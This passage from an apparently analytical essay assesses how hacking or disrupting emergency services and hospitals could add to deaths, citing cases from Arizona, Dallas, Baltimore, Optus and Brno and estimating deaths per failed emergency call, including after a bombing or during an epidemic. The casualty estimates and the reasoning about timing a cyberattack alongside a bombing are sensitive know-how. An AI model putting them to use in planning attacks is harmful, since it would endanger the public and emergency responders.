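Amateurs have disrupted emergency services without AI. In October 2016 an 18-year-old in Arizona shared a link that made iPhones dial 911 repeatedly, and police in one suburb received more than 100 such calls within minutes. He said he had released the wrong version of his code by mistake. One night in April 2017, somebody used radio signals to set off all 156 emergency sirens in Dallas. Residents made about 4,400 emergency calls in the next few hours, and some waited up to six minutes for an answer. Neither incident is known to have killed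 anyone, but the Dallas delay could have been fatal to someone who was bleeding heavily.

Emergency services can usually keep working during an outage, though more slowly. When hackers hit Baltimore's dispatch system in March 2018, staff took down callers' details by hand for about 17 hours, and calls still got through. But when a fault at the Australian phone company Optus in September 2025 caused more than 400 emergency calls to fail over about 13 hours, officials linked it to at least two deaths. At that rate, roughly one death for every 200 failed calls, about 5,000 calls would have to fail to kill two dozen people. This estimate is very rough, and failed calls would probably be much more deadly just after a bombing, when more callers would have life-threatening injuries.

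Even then, the original attack would probably cause most of the deaths. If a bombing seriously wounded 100 people and ten of them would normally die, a delay that raised the number to 15 would add five deaths. The attacker would also have to time the hacking correctly, and preparing it could alert the police before the bombing.

An outbreak would give a cyberattack more time to do harm. In March 2020, as Covid-19 was spreading through Europe, hackers attacked the university hospital in Brno, which housed one of the Czech Republic's largest testing laboratories. The hospital had to postpone operations and send some patients elsewhere. If many hospitals lost the use of their computers during a severe epidemic and turned patients away, nearby hospitals might have no beds for them.
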